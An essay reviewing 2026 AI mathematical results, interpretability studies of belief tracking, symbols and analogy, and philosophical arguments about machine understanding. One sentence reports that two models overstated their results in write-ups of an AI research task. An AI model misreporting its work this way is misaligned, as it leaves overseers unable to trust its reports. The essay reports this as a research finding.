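The methods might not have been new, even if the answers were. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer reports finding this trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer calls both solutions deeply creative.

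Those solutions are among 372 results that OpenAI released in October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviews the full set. One result was a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The paper reporting it introduced a new technique, but described its contribution as making two existing methods work together. Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and internal Claude models proved the full hypothesis in November.

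Another result showed that no algorithm can tell, for every equation of a certain type, whether it has a solution in fractions. The problem had stayed open because the usual approach required defining the whole numbers within the fractions by a certain kind of formula, and nobody could do that. The model's proof works without defining them at all.

Much of this originality therefore consists of combining known ideas in ways nobody had thought of. On Gopnik's view of language models, this might still count as imitation in a broad sense, but so would much of human mathematics. Sauer mentions the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks that they use repeatedly.

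### Counting successes and failures

A few impressive proofs do not show how often machines succeed. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. Thirty-two were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four.

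An older estimate of the normal pace is similar. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half were still unproved after a century. At that rate, we would expect about 0.35 of 100 problems to be resolved in six months (100 × (1 − 2^(−0.005))). The two lists of problems differ, but hardly enough to explain a ninetyfold increase.

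Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues report a similar share, 21%, for OpenAI's October release. These figures do not support the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples, though a single number can refute a claim about all numbers and a computer can search through candidates much faster than a person. The comparison is rough because people and machines did not solve the same problems.

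Companies can also choose which successes to announce. When OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in August 2026, for less than $2,000 each, Willison (2026) noted that it had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The October release was more informative. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on 9% of them. It fully solved 63% of those, or about 6% of the total.

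The 6% success rate is higher than the human rate on the same problems, which was zero because a problem is open only if everyone who has tried it has failed. For the same reason, these results cannot show that machines are better mathematicians than people. A test using only problems that every machine had failed to solve would favor people in the same way.

It is also hard to tell how much help the model had. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says that almost all the October results came from a single AI agent given a single prompt. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders cannot check the other prompts for hints.

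A single clear case, even without controls, is enough to refute the claim that no machine could make an original discovery. However, it does not show how people would have done with the same problems, time and access to earlier work, or which part of the system made the difference. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* has a more controlled design, with a published list of unsolved problems and a computer program that checks proposed solutions to each. One problem asks for a grid of 668 rows and columns, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. Because the list is fixed, anyone can see which problems a model has failed to solve, but it favours problems that ask for a particular object over those that need a general argument.

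### Inventing methods and judging ideas

Models have done worse at some other kinds of research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for training neural networks. Researchers had recently found a good one that the models had not seen, so Epoch AI could measure originality against a known human result. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement the human method gave, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but also did not fully solve the task. They already knew about the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

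Choosing which experiments to run is another part of research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model or human expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. This made the comparison much fairer than one based on unsolved problems. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, meaning it needed about 43% as much computing power to get equally far.

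Models did poorly when they had to judge ideas without running experiments. For *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked models which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten percentage points, so the model may have done little better than guessing. Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models in November. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, the model behind the spanning tree method, scored below it.

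Feedback may explain much of this contrast. A model working on a proof can check each step, and in TasteVal it could learn from one experiment before choosing the next. In TASTE it had only the proposals. The right answers in TASTE are also expert opinions, so a model that disagrees with them is not necessarily wrong, whereas a proof that Lean accepts is correct whatever experts think. But feedback does not explain everything, because the models that failed to invent a good training method could also run experiments.

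### Solutions and understanding

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration criticising AI companies for using famous problems as a benchmark. Tao (2026) posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only "a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. In the past, a solution was a sure sign of new insight. Mathematicians then discussed and simplified it for years, until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that this process will break down if machines produce solutions faster than people can absorb them.

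Like the medical licensing exam, a famous problem may have construct validity as a test of people but not of machines.

A failed attempt can also be valuable. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026), himself a medallist, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 give 7, 19, 37 and 61, then 12, 18 and 24, and finally 6 and 6. He discovered that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always leads to a constant, n × (n − 1) × … × 1. He would not have learned this if someone had handed him a proof of the theorem.

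In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees with the medallists that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but notes that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully understood. Some human proofs run to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. Nguyen adds that if famous problems turn out to be easy for machines, we will have learned something about what those problems required. In the second response, M. Levent Doğan also agrees about understanding, but finds it odd to blame machines for being good at producing papers when universities and journals have long rewarded mathematicians for doing so.

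Nguyen is right that no mathematician understands everything they use. But when a human proof is too long for one person, different people have usually understood different parts of it, whereas at first there may be nobody who understands any part of a machine's proof. People can sometimes catch up quickly, as when experts wrote a clear explanation of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof within days of PSI's announcement. Explaining the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release will take much longer. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians could do "all sorts of new things" with the ideas in these papers, if and when they understand them.

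## Evidence from inside the models

A proof or a correct answer does not show how a machine reached it, so some researchers look inside the model. If a model is free to download, they can record every number in it, change any of them and run it again, which nobody can do with a brain.

Most language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. At each word, every layer updates a long list of numbers, which is the model's activity at that point. The layers contain attention heads, small components that copy information from earlier words to later ones.

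### Reading activity and changing it

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's activity. For example, they might run a model on 200 stories, half about a blue cup and half about a red one, and save its activity at the last word of each. They would then train the probe on the activity from 150 of the stories and test it on the other 50. If the probe nearly always predicts the right colour, the activity contains information about the colour.

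A classifier's ability to detect information in a model's internal activity does not show that the model uses that information. The noise of a car reveals its speed, but muffling the noise would not slow the car. In one of the video models, a classifier could detect a hidden ball that the model's predictions mostly left out.

To find out what a model uses, researchers need a causal intervention, in which they change the activity and see whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, did this with short stories about people filling containers. A simplified version goes like this:

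1. Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Asked what Carla believes is in the cup, the model answers "coffee".
2. In a second story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer is "tea".
3. The researchers save the activity at the last word of the second story and insert it at the same place in the first.

When they did this after layer 56 of the 80 layers in Meta's Llama-3-70B, the model answered "tea", so the activity there evidently encoded the drink itself. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The activity in those layers seems to encode something like "the drink mentioned first", which is tea in the second story but beer in the first.

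Prakash and colleagues call this process a lookback. The model labels characters, objects and drinks by the order in which they appear, and later uses the labels to retrieve the right drink. In stories where one character can see the other, a further lookback adds information about what the other character did.

### False beliefs, old photographs and copied lists

A lookback could be useful for many tasks, so finding one doesn't show whether models have a mechanism specific to beliefs. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) tested this with three kinds of task that share the same structure, mainly in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers with 40 attention heads each.

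| Task | The old version survives | The new version replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief: where would Alice look for the food truck? | Alice leaves before the truck moves | Alice sees the truck move |
| Photograph: where does the photo show the truck? | The photographer takes the photo before the move | The photographer takes it after the move |
| Python code: what is in list b? | b is a separate copy of list a, and then a changes | b is another name for list a, and then a changes |

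In the middle column, the belief, photograph or copy no longer matches the world, which Sahin and colleagues call divergence. To separate divergence from the answer itself, they used pairs of stories with the same answer. In one story, the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane without Alice seeing. In the other, it moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue while she watches. In both stories, she would go to Elm Avenue.

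They then took the output of a single head from the first story and inserted it into the second. If the head carried only the answer, nothing should change. If it signalled that Alice's belief was out of date, the model's answer should shift towards Juniper Lane, where the truck used to be in the second story.

The heads that passed this test were mostly in layers 29 to 35. When the researchers instead kept divergence the same and changed the answer, the important heads were mostly in layers 36 to 46. The first group seems to detect divergence and the second to retrieve the answer. When the two stories differed in both respects, each head's effect was close to the sum of its two separate effects (correlation of 0.98).

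Largely the same heads detected divergence in all three tasks. Their effects in the belief stories correlated at 0.76 with their effects in the photograph stories and at 0.87 with those in the code. The researchers also measured how the outputs of 22 of these heads differed between cases with and without divergence, then added that difference to the heads' outputs. A difference measured on photographs shifted the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than one measured on beliefs did. A difference measured on code had 75% of the effect.

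The transfer was much weaker in other directions. The change from code had only 23% as much effect on photographs as the photographs' own change, and the change from beliefs had 36% as much effect on code as code's own change. The tasks therefore share part of a mechanism, but each may also use parts that the others don't.

Sahin and colleagues think the divergence heads send a signal that controls which version the retrieval heads fetch. When they removed this signal from false-belief stories, the retrieval heads switched to the truck's current location, but the model still answered correctly 94% of the time, compared with 97% before. Adding the signal to true-belief stories lowered accuracy more, from 93% to 64%. The signal clearly influences what the retrieval heads fetch, but the model must also have other ways of reaching an answer.

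A partial repeat with Google's Gemma-2-27B again found divergence heads in earlier layers than retrieval heads, and overlap between the heads used for beliefs and photographs. But the study used only three story templates, and every false belief in them had once been true. Nobody has shown that the same heads handle beliefs that were never true, such as Sam's belief that a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" contains chocolate. The researchers also accept that some other part of the model may be specific to beliefs.

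### Is human theory of mind a specialised system?

Deborah Zaitchik introduced the photograph task in 1990 to find out whether young children struggle with minds in particular or with any representation that conflicts with reality. In 2003 Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher used brain scans to argue that human theory of mind is specialised, because the right temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the right ear, responds much more to stories about false beliefs than to matched stories about false photographs. Alicia Callejas and colleagues questioned this comparison in 2011, asking whether it tests theory of mind or working memory.

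The results from Qwen weaken one argument for a specialised system, that a false-belief task cannot be solved without one. They do not weaken the evidence from brain scans, because people could have a specialised system for a task that a general one can also do. Language models also train on a great deal of computer code, which involves keeping track of whether a list is a copy, so they have had unusual practice at this kind of task.

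The model's divergence heads also do not seem to correspond to the brain region. A 2022 study found that activity in that region reflects what someone believes, whether or not the belief is true. The heads instead signal whether a belief is out of date, regardless of its content.

### Keeping belief and reality apart

A model also has to keep what a character believes separate from what is true. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (July 2026), Steele, Wen and Han studied this with statements such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The beliefs in these statements are simply wrong rather than out of date.

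The researchers searched for the small part of a model's activity that controls the colour it names. When they copied this part from a story with a red cup into one with a blue cup, the answer changed to red. They expected that different parts might control answers about Anna's belief and answers about the real cup. But the part they found using belief questions also changed answers about reality, with 87% to 95% of its usual effect in three model families. They call it a value slot because it seems to hold a colour without marking whether that colour is the one Anna believes the cup to be or the cup's real colour.

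A probe would have suggested a different conclusion. In one of the models, a probe trained on the activity at the colour word perfectly classified the colour as a belief or a fact, but this information was not in the part of the model that controlled the answer.

The choice between belief and reality happens later, at the end of the question. Given only "The cup is", models usually named the real colour, red. The researchers then copied in a small part of the activity from a text in which someone believed a different object was, say, green. The model switched to blue, the colour Anna believed the cup was, and not to green. The copied activity had therefore selected the belief without carrying over the colour green. Steele and colleagues call this activity a router, and found that a separate router selects reality.

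This kind of search can find a way to control a model that the model does not normally use. To check for this, the researchers removed the routers from the model OLMo-2-7B without copying anything in. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 0% on beliefs and from 100% to 2% on reality, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

This agrees with Sahin and colleagues' finding that one process selects a version of the world and another supplies its contents. But the two teams used different methods and models, so the router and the divergence heads may not be the same thing.

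### Symbols that nobody built in

The old dispute about analogy is over symbols. A symbol here is like x in algebra, which can stand for anything while the rule stays the same. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the human mind must work with symbols, and some psychologists think people are born with the mechanisms for doing so. One piece of evidence is that seven-month-old babies can learn patterns such as ABA and ABB and recognise them in new syllables.

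Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the same patterns to Llama-3-70B using random words. After "lamp sky lamp" and "dog tree dog", for example, "car hat" should continue with "car". The model was right 95% of the time. The researchers found three groups of attention heads that worked in sequence:

1. Early heads compare the words in each example and mark the last one as an A or a B, whatever the word is.
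2. Middle heads use the earlier examples to predict whether an A or a B comes next.
3. Late heads find the word that is playing that part in the current example.

To test the first step, the researchers compared examples such as "cup pen cup" and "pen cup cup". The final "cup" is an A in the first example and a B in the second. Swapping the early heads' output at that word pushed the model towards the answer for the other pattern, so the heads must carry the word's role as well as the word itself. Switching off the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Switching off the least important heads in the same layers had little effect until almost all of them were off.

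The early and middle heads' outputs also contained traces of the particular words, so the symbols were not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on these patterns from scratch. They then edited a network's activity to turn an A into a B, or the reverse, and counted how often its answer flipped to the other pattern. With a vocabulary of 100 words, networks reached 95% accuracy, but only 5% of their answers flipped. With 500 words or more, nearly all flipped. So two networks can do equally well on a task even if only one of them relies on symbols.

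The difference can show up when the test changes. In another experiment with 100 words, half the words appeared only as A and half only as B during training. The networks did very well until the researchers swapped the roles, then failed. Varied training mattered more than the network's design. Even a network with no attention heads developed the same evidence of symbols, though it needed about twice as much training.

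These findings complicate an argument in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that combining ideas, producing new sentences and learning from a few examples are no longer good evidence that people think in symbols, because neural networks can now do these things too. But if networks acquire these abilities by developing symbols of their own, Fodor and Pylyshyn were partly right about what such thinking requires, though wrong about whether a network could learn it. Griffiths and colleagues allow for this possibility, and they also note that networks learn from language, code and mathematics, which people had already organised symbolically.

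### Where analogies go wrong

In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) looked inside three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters as they completed analogies such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to". They kept only problems where the model knew both facts, so ignorance of who wrote *1984* could not explain a mistake. They also dropped problems the model could answer without the first pair.

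When a model answered correctly, its activity at "Jane Austen" and "1984" usually contained the relation "author of". When it answered incorrectly, that relation was often missing, although general facts about Austen and the novel were still present.

The researchers then tried two repairs. First, they replaced the opening pair with one that had worked in a different problem, such as another book and its author. This corrected 32% to 38% of the errors, depending on the model. For the remaining errors, they copied activity from the second item, here "Jane Austen", to the word "as". This corrected 26% to 38% of them. In the cases corrected by the second repair, the model had apparently found the relation but failed to pass it on to the next pair.

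Lee and colleagues contrast this with people, who mainly have trouble finding the relation and can apply it fairly easily once they find it. The contrast is plausible but rests on earlier research that used different problems. The second repair used whichever combination of layers worked best, so its success rate is somewhat inflated.

The results on stories are weaker. A probe of the middle layers was about 83% accurate at telling analogous stories from ones that merely shared words, and the matching parts of two stories had more similar activity when the model chose correctly. Nobody changed this activity to see whether the model would choose differently, so the similarity might be a by-product rather than a cause of the correct choice.

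### Do good analogies form parallelograms?

In 1973 David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed that people represent concepts as points in a mental space, and that an analogy is a parallelogram. To solve "A is to B as C is to what?", we take the step from A to B and repeat it from C:

D = B − A + C

Suppose man is at (1, 1), woman at (1, 4) and king at (6, 1). To answer "man is to woman as king is to what?", we subtract man from woman and add king, which gives (1, 4) − (1, 1) + (6, 1) = (6, 4). Queen should be at that point. Real models of word meaning use hundreds of coordinates.

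In 2020 Joshua Peterson and colleagues found that a much cruder rule, picking a word similar to C, predicted people's answers better than this theory did. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026), Liu, Marjieh and colleagues suspected that the theory describes good analogies and that people often fail to think of one. They gave the same 846 problems to six language models and asked 390 people to rate a selection of the answers from 1 to 7.

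People rated the answers of five of the six models higher than human answers, though by 0.18 points at most. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to", models offered "shock", which scored 6.38, while the best human answer, "chaos", scored 5.62. The models' overall advantage came mainly from a long tail of weak human answers. When the researchers compared only the most common answers, no model did significantly better than people, and two did slightly worse.

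Liu and colleagues measured how well answers completed the parallelogram in GloVe, an older set of word coordinates based on which words occur near each other. The more a model's answers did better than people's on this measure, the more its ratings tended to exceed theirs. Being similar to C gave no such advantage. The same was true of the most common answers, so the parallelogram theory captures something about which analogies people find good. But it poorly explains how people come up with them, since the cruder rule was still better overall at predicting which answers people and models gave.

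The models might have done well because they use parallelograms internally. The researchers checked four models and found that parallelograms in their internal activity predicted people's ratings much less well than those in GloVe. This makes the explanation less likely, but the researchers did not intervene on the activity, so they could have missed a parallelogram in a part they did not examine. Whether the models use parallelograms matters little for the theory of human analogy, because the main evidence is people's ratings, and the models were useful mostly for producing better answers to rate.

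### From these models to stronger ones

Companies do not let outsiders look inside their strongest models. Almost all the mechanisms described here were found in models released by the end of 2024, which had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

Some of the findings probably carry over to larger models. Prakash and colleagues found lookbacks in models of 14, 70 and 405 billion parameters from two companies, and Steele and colleagues found a value slot and routers in three model families. If such different models develop similar mechanisms, a larger model trained in much the same way is likely to have something similar.

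A model's size can change the mechanism it uses. The small networks that Li and Webb trained developed only the first of the three groups of heads in Llama-3-70B, and applied the rule differently. Reasoning models differ further, because they can write "Alice did not see the truck move" and then use that sentence as input. The heads may still work the same way at each step, but the answer also depends on the text the model has written. The studies also used short, regular stories. On stories that a program had designed to be difficult, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9%, so a mechanism that explains success on simple stories may not be enough for harder ones.

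### What a mechanism implies about people

A shared mechanism is stronger evidence that a model and a person think alike than matching answers are. But they may share it because the task has few other good solutions. Networks of quite different designs developed symbols once their training was varied enough, which makes it more plausible that a child could acquire symbols by learning. Because the designs differed so much, finding symbols in a network reveals little about the brain in particular.

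If a model does a task with a different mechanism from people's, then the human mechanism is not the only way to do it. The model's mechanism can also suggest new experiments on people. If people detect out-of-date beliefs with a general mechanism like Qwen's, a brain injury or anything else that disrupts it should make out-of-date photographs as hard for them as out-of-date beliefs. If they have a specialised system for beliefs, some people should have trouble with beliefs but not photographs.

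## Whether success shows understanding

Language models can prove new theorems, and researchers can trace part of how a model handles a false belief. People still disagree about whether models understand anything, partly because "understand" has several meanings. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, a review from 2026, set out the main ones:

- reliable use, or getting things right in many situations, including new ones;
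- an internal model, or representing how the parts of a subject depend on one another;
- grounding, or having the right causal connection to the things in question;
- conscious grasp, or having the experience of understanding.

The review compares two imaginary programs that predict how far an object will fall in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past measurements. The other uses the formula d = ½gt², where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula ignores air resistance, and on one test it gets 76% of the answers right, while the table gets 83%.

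If understanding just means scoring well on this test, the table understands falling objects better than the formula does. If understanding requires an internal model, the formula understands them better, because it represents how distance depends on time. The formula is also more reliable to use once the test includes times that are missing from the table. For example, the table has no answer for 2.5 seconds, while the formula gives about 31 metres. Chen and colleagues point out that AI researchers often don't make clear whether they consider a high score to be understanding or only evidence of it.

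Having an internal model may not be enough for understanding either. *Beyond World Models* (2025) borrows Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer built from dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. Someone could track every domino and predict which will fall next, yet miss that a certain row stays standing because 641 is prime. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that neural networks often have internal models that track real regularities and support reliable prediction. But he thinks these models generally fall short of scientific understanding, partly because they do little to unify different phenomena.

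### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a locked room. Chinese speakers pass in written messages. The person follows a book of instructions for matching symbols to other symbols and passes back replies that seem sensible. The person still does not understand Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that the person lacks, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

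Searle grants from the start that the machine uses symbols reliably, but denies that it knows what they mean in the way a conscious speaker does. Better test scores therefore cannot refute his argument, which does not imply that a machine will fail any test.

The best-known reply is that the person is only one part of the system. No single brain cell understands Chinese, but a brain can, and perhaps the person, the book and the notes together can too. Searle answered that the person could memorise the book and do all the work mentally. The whole system would then be inside the person, who, he argued, would still not understand Chinese.

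That answer relies on an intuition about a situation nobody could be in. Llama-3-70B does roughly 140 billion additions and multiplications for each piece of text it produces. A person who did one per second would need over 4,000 years to write the first word. Intuitions about what such a process could understand are hard to trust. The reply shows that the person's ignorance of Chinese does not settle whether the system understands it, but it does not show that the system does.

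There is no accepted way to measure the experience of understanding, and philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires it. Chen and colleagues give an example in favour of the view that it does. Someone may know that the Sun is 1.3 million times the size of the Earth, but seeing them to scale, as a bowling ball and a peppercorn, seems to add something. Against this view, people often feel they understand something when they do not.

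### A machine that looks everything up

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. Each time someone types a message, the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It would do as well as a person in any Turing test of that length, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster.

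Block uses the example to argue against the idea that understanding is nothing more than the right behaviour. Unlike the table of falling objects, his table has no gaps, so no test within the length it covers could reveal its lack of understanding, which can be found only by examining how it works.

No real machine could work this way, though, because the table would be too large. Suppose that only two characters, on average, could sensibly follow each character in a conversation. A conversation of 300 characters, or about 50 words, would then have 2³⁰⁰ versions, or about 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any machine that can hold a conversation has to be far smaller than the table, so it must exploit patterns that many conversations share. Block showed that good conversation does not guarantee understanding, but such conversation is still good evidence that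 a machine is doing more than looking up whole answers, provided that the test is broad and the items are new.

### The octopus and the bear

In a 2020 paper on grounding, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders.

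The octopus handles small talk well. Then the other islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus could not help, because it does not know what bears or sticks are. They defined meaning as a link between words and what a speaker wants to communicate, and concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning.

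The octopus argument claims that a system trained only on text could not give useful advice about fending off a bear, and that it would not understand what its words mean. The first claim has not held up for large language models, which can give sensible advice about bears. They have an advantage over the octopus, which overheard only two people, because they were trained on a great deal of text about bears and sticks. The second claim could be true however good the advice is.

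The best answer to the octopus argument is that most people's words also get their meaning second-hand. Nobody alive has met Napoleon, but we can talk about him because we belong to a community of speakers that stretches back to people who did. Chen and colleagues report that some philosophers extend this to language models, which learned the name from the same community. Critics reply that properly connecting a word to what it refers to requires senses or an intention to communicate. Many current models also learn from pictures and sound, so the octopus no longer represents them well.

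If grounding depends only on a system's history, no test could detect it. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient named Alex. Conversations with a different but very similar Alex would have left the program in exactly the same state. Some people would say that it understands only the Alex it talked to, although nothing in its behaviour or inner workings refers to one more than the other.

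### Defining a concept and misusing it

Searle and Block both allow that a machine might behave perfectly. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that models fail even to use concepts reliably, and that ordinary exams miss this failure. Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has 8 syllables instead of 7 will both define and write haiku incorrectly. A correct definition is therefore good evidence that a person understands the concept. If models misunderstand in other ways, a correct definition is much weaker evidence that they understand it.

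The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to say whether examples fitted the concept, produce an example, and edit one. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, then acknowledged that it didn't.

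After defining a concept correctly, models got 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong. They also misjudged about 28% of the examples, which the paper reports as 55% because it doubles the error rate so that guessing would count as 100%.

Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to judge examples the models themselves had produced. On average, a model contradicted itself about 11% of the time, once the same doubling is undone. This was mainly a problem for some of the models. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, while the reasoning model o3-mini did so under 2% of the time.

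The weakest part of the paper is its comparison with people, because no people took the test. The researchers instead give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions without deep understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by requiring several correct judgments as well as a definition, and found that models then did only modestly better on further questions. That makes the finding about models more convincing, but they still did not measure how many students would fail. Rhyme is also an awkward test for a language model, which receives words as pieces of text and never hears them.

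Beger and colleagues found similar contradictions when newer models stated an ARC rule and then misapplied it, but they did not formally test people for these contradictions either. When the task was to judge whether pairs of grids followed a rule, the wrong answers that were hardest to reject were generally ones that people had produced. This suggests that some of the models' errors come from plausible misreadings that people also make.

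Some failures to apply knowledge are also easy to repair. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) studied fairly small models that were better at recognising mental states than at using them to predict behaviour. Adding worked examples to the prompt often helped substantially, even when they came from a different kind of situation. However, better predictions sometimes came with worse judgments. The models often had the knowledge, but someone who uses them without supplying examples would not get the benefit.

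### "Just" a next-word predictor

Another common objection to machine understanding is that a language model only predicts the next word. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, reply that the same reasoning would make people "just next-child producers", because evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. A simple goal can produce complicated abilities if they help to achieve it, and predicting what people write is easier for a system that can work out what they are trying to do.

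Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. Our ancestors lived in a world that may have been much richer than a collection of text, so evolution might favour thought more than text prediction does. Whether it does is a question for research, and saying that models "just" predict text does not settle it. Developers also train most current models in other ways after the initial training on text.

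A second dismissal is that a model is "just a machine". Defining thinking as human settles the matter, but we learn nothing about machines from it. Hussain and colleagues, who do not argue that language models think, point out that biologists learned a great deal once they were willing to ask whether animals have emotions or self-awareness. Keller and Eisenmann add that people who conclude from a few failures that an ability is completely absent treat it as all or nothing, although abilities such as theory of mind vary even among people.

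Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two ways in which people judge machines unfairly by human standards. One is to attribute a failure to a lack of ability when it has another cause. In one study, people beat language models at matching subjects and verbs in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When a later researcher gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

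The other mistake is to assume that a system lacks an ability because its method differs from ours. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a model that can add because it has learned a general method, though not the one people use. A model with a giant table of memorised sums cannot add, because it would fail on a new sum. They judge a method by how general and flexible it is. This is a sensible standard for reliable use, and it explains what is wrong with a lookup table, but it does not address grounding or conscious grasp.

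This complaint is also in tension with the usual practice of giving models human exams. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) list the use of tests designed for people among the assumptions researchers carry over from humans to machines. If a machine may succeed by unfamiliar means, it may also fail where people would not, which is what Mancoridis and colleagues worry about.

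### The claim that human-level AI has arrived

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued that current AI already has human-level general intelligence, which they informally defined as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their main argument about evidence. They argue that we infer other people's understanding from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that we should treat machines the same way.

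According to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, they described three levels of evidence: ordinary conversation, expert work such as winning medals in mathematical olympiads, and revolutionary scientific discovery. They thought the best models had reached the first two levels, and that the third was more than we ask of individual people. Given the proofs that models produced later in 2026, it is now arguable that models have reached the third level too.

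The comment also answers the objection that models make things up by noting that people have false memories. To the objection that models need far more data than a child, it replies that a chess master who took ten years to learn is no less skilled than one who reached the same level in a year. It answers the objection that models have no bodies with the example of Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

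Readers of Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, found some of these answers too quick. Daniel Story noted that the comment calls the demand for a body a bias towards humans, yet bases its own definition of intelligence on human tasks, some of which involve moving. Will Conner objected that Hawking had a body and pursued goals of his own. Conner thinks bodies matter because an intelligent system has to respond to feedback from its surroundings. His argument is better than the one the comment answers, but it counts less against models that can run experiments or play an unfamiliar game and learn from the results.

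The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a more serious objection, that the same behaviour is weaker evidence of intelligence in a language model than in a person. Behaviour is good evidence in other people because we know that they work much as we do, and we know that a language model does not. Similarly, we normally recognise fruit in a shop at a glance, but we should look more carefully if we know that people have been making convincing imitations.

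Maudlin is right that background knowledge matters, which is why a medical exam might be a valid test of people but not of machines. But weaker evidence can still be strong enough if there is enough of it and the controls are good. Maudlin also says, citing the lookup table, that no output could ever be sufficient by itself. That is correct about what is possible in principle, but it does not show how likely it is that a real model, which is far too small to be such a table, lacks intelligence.

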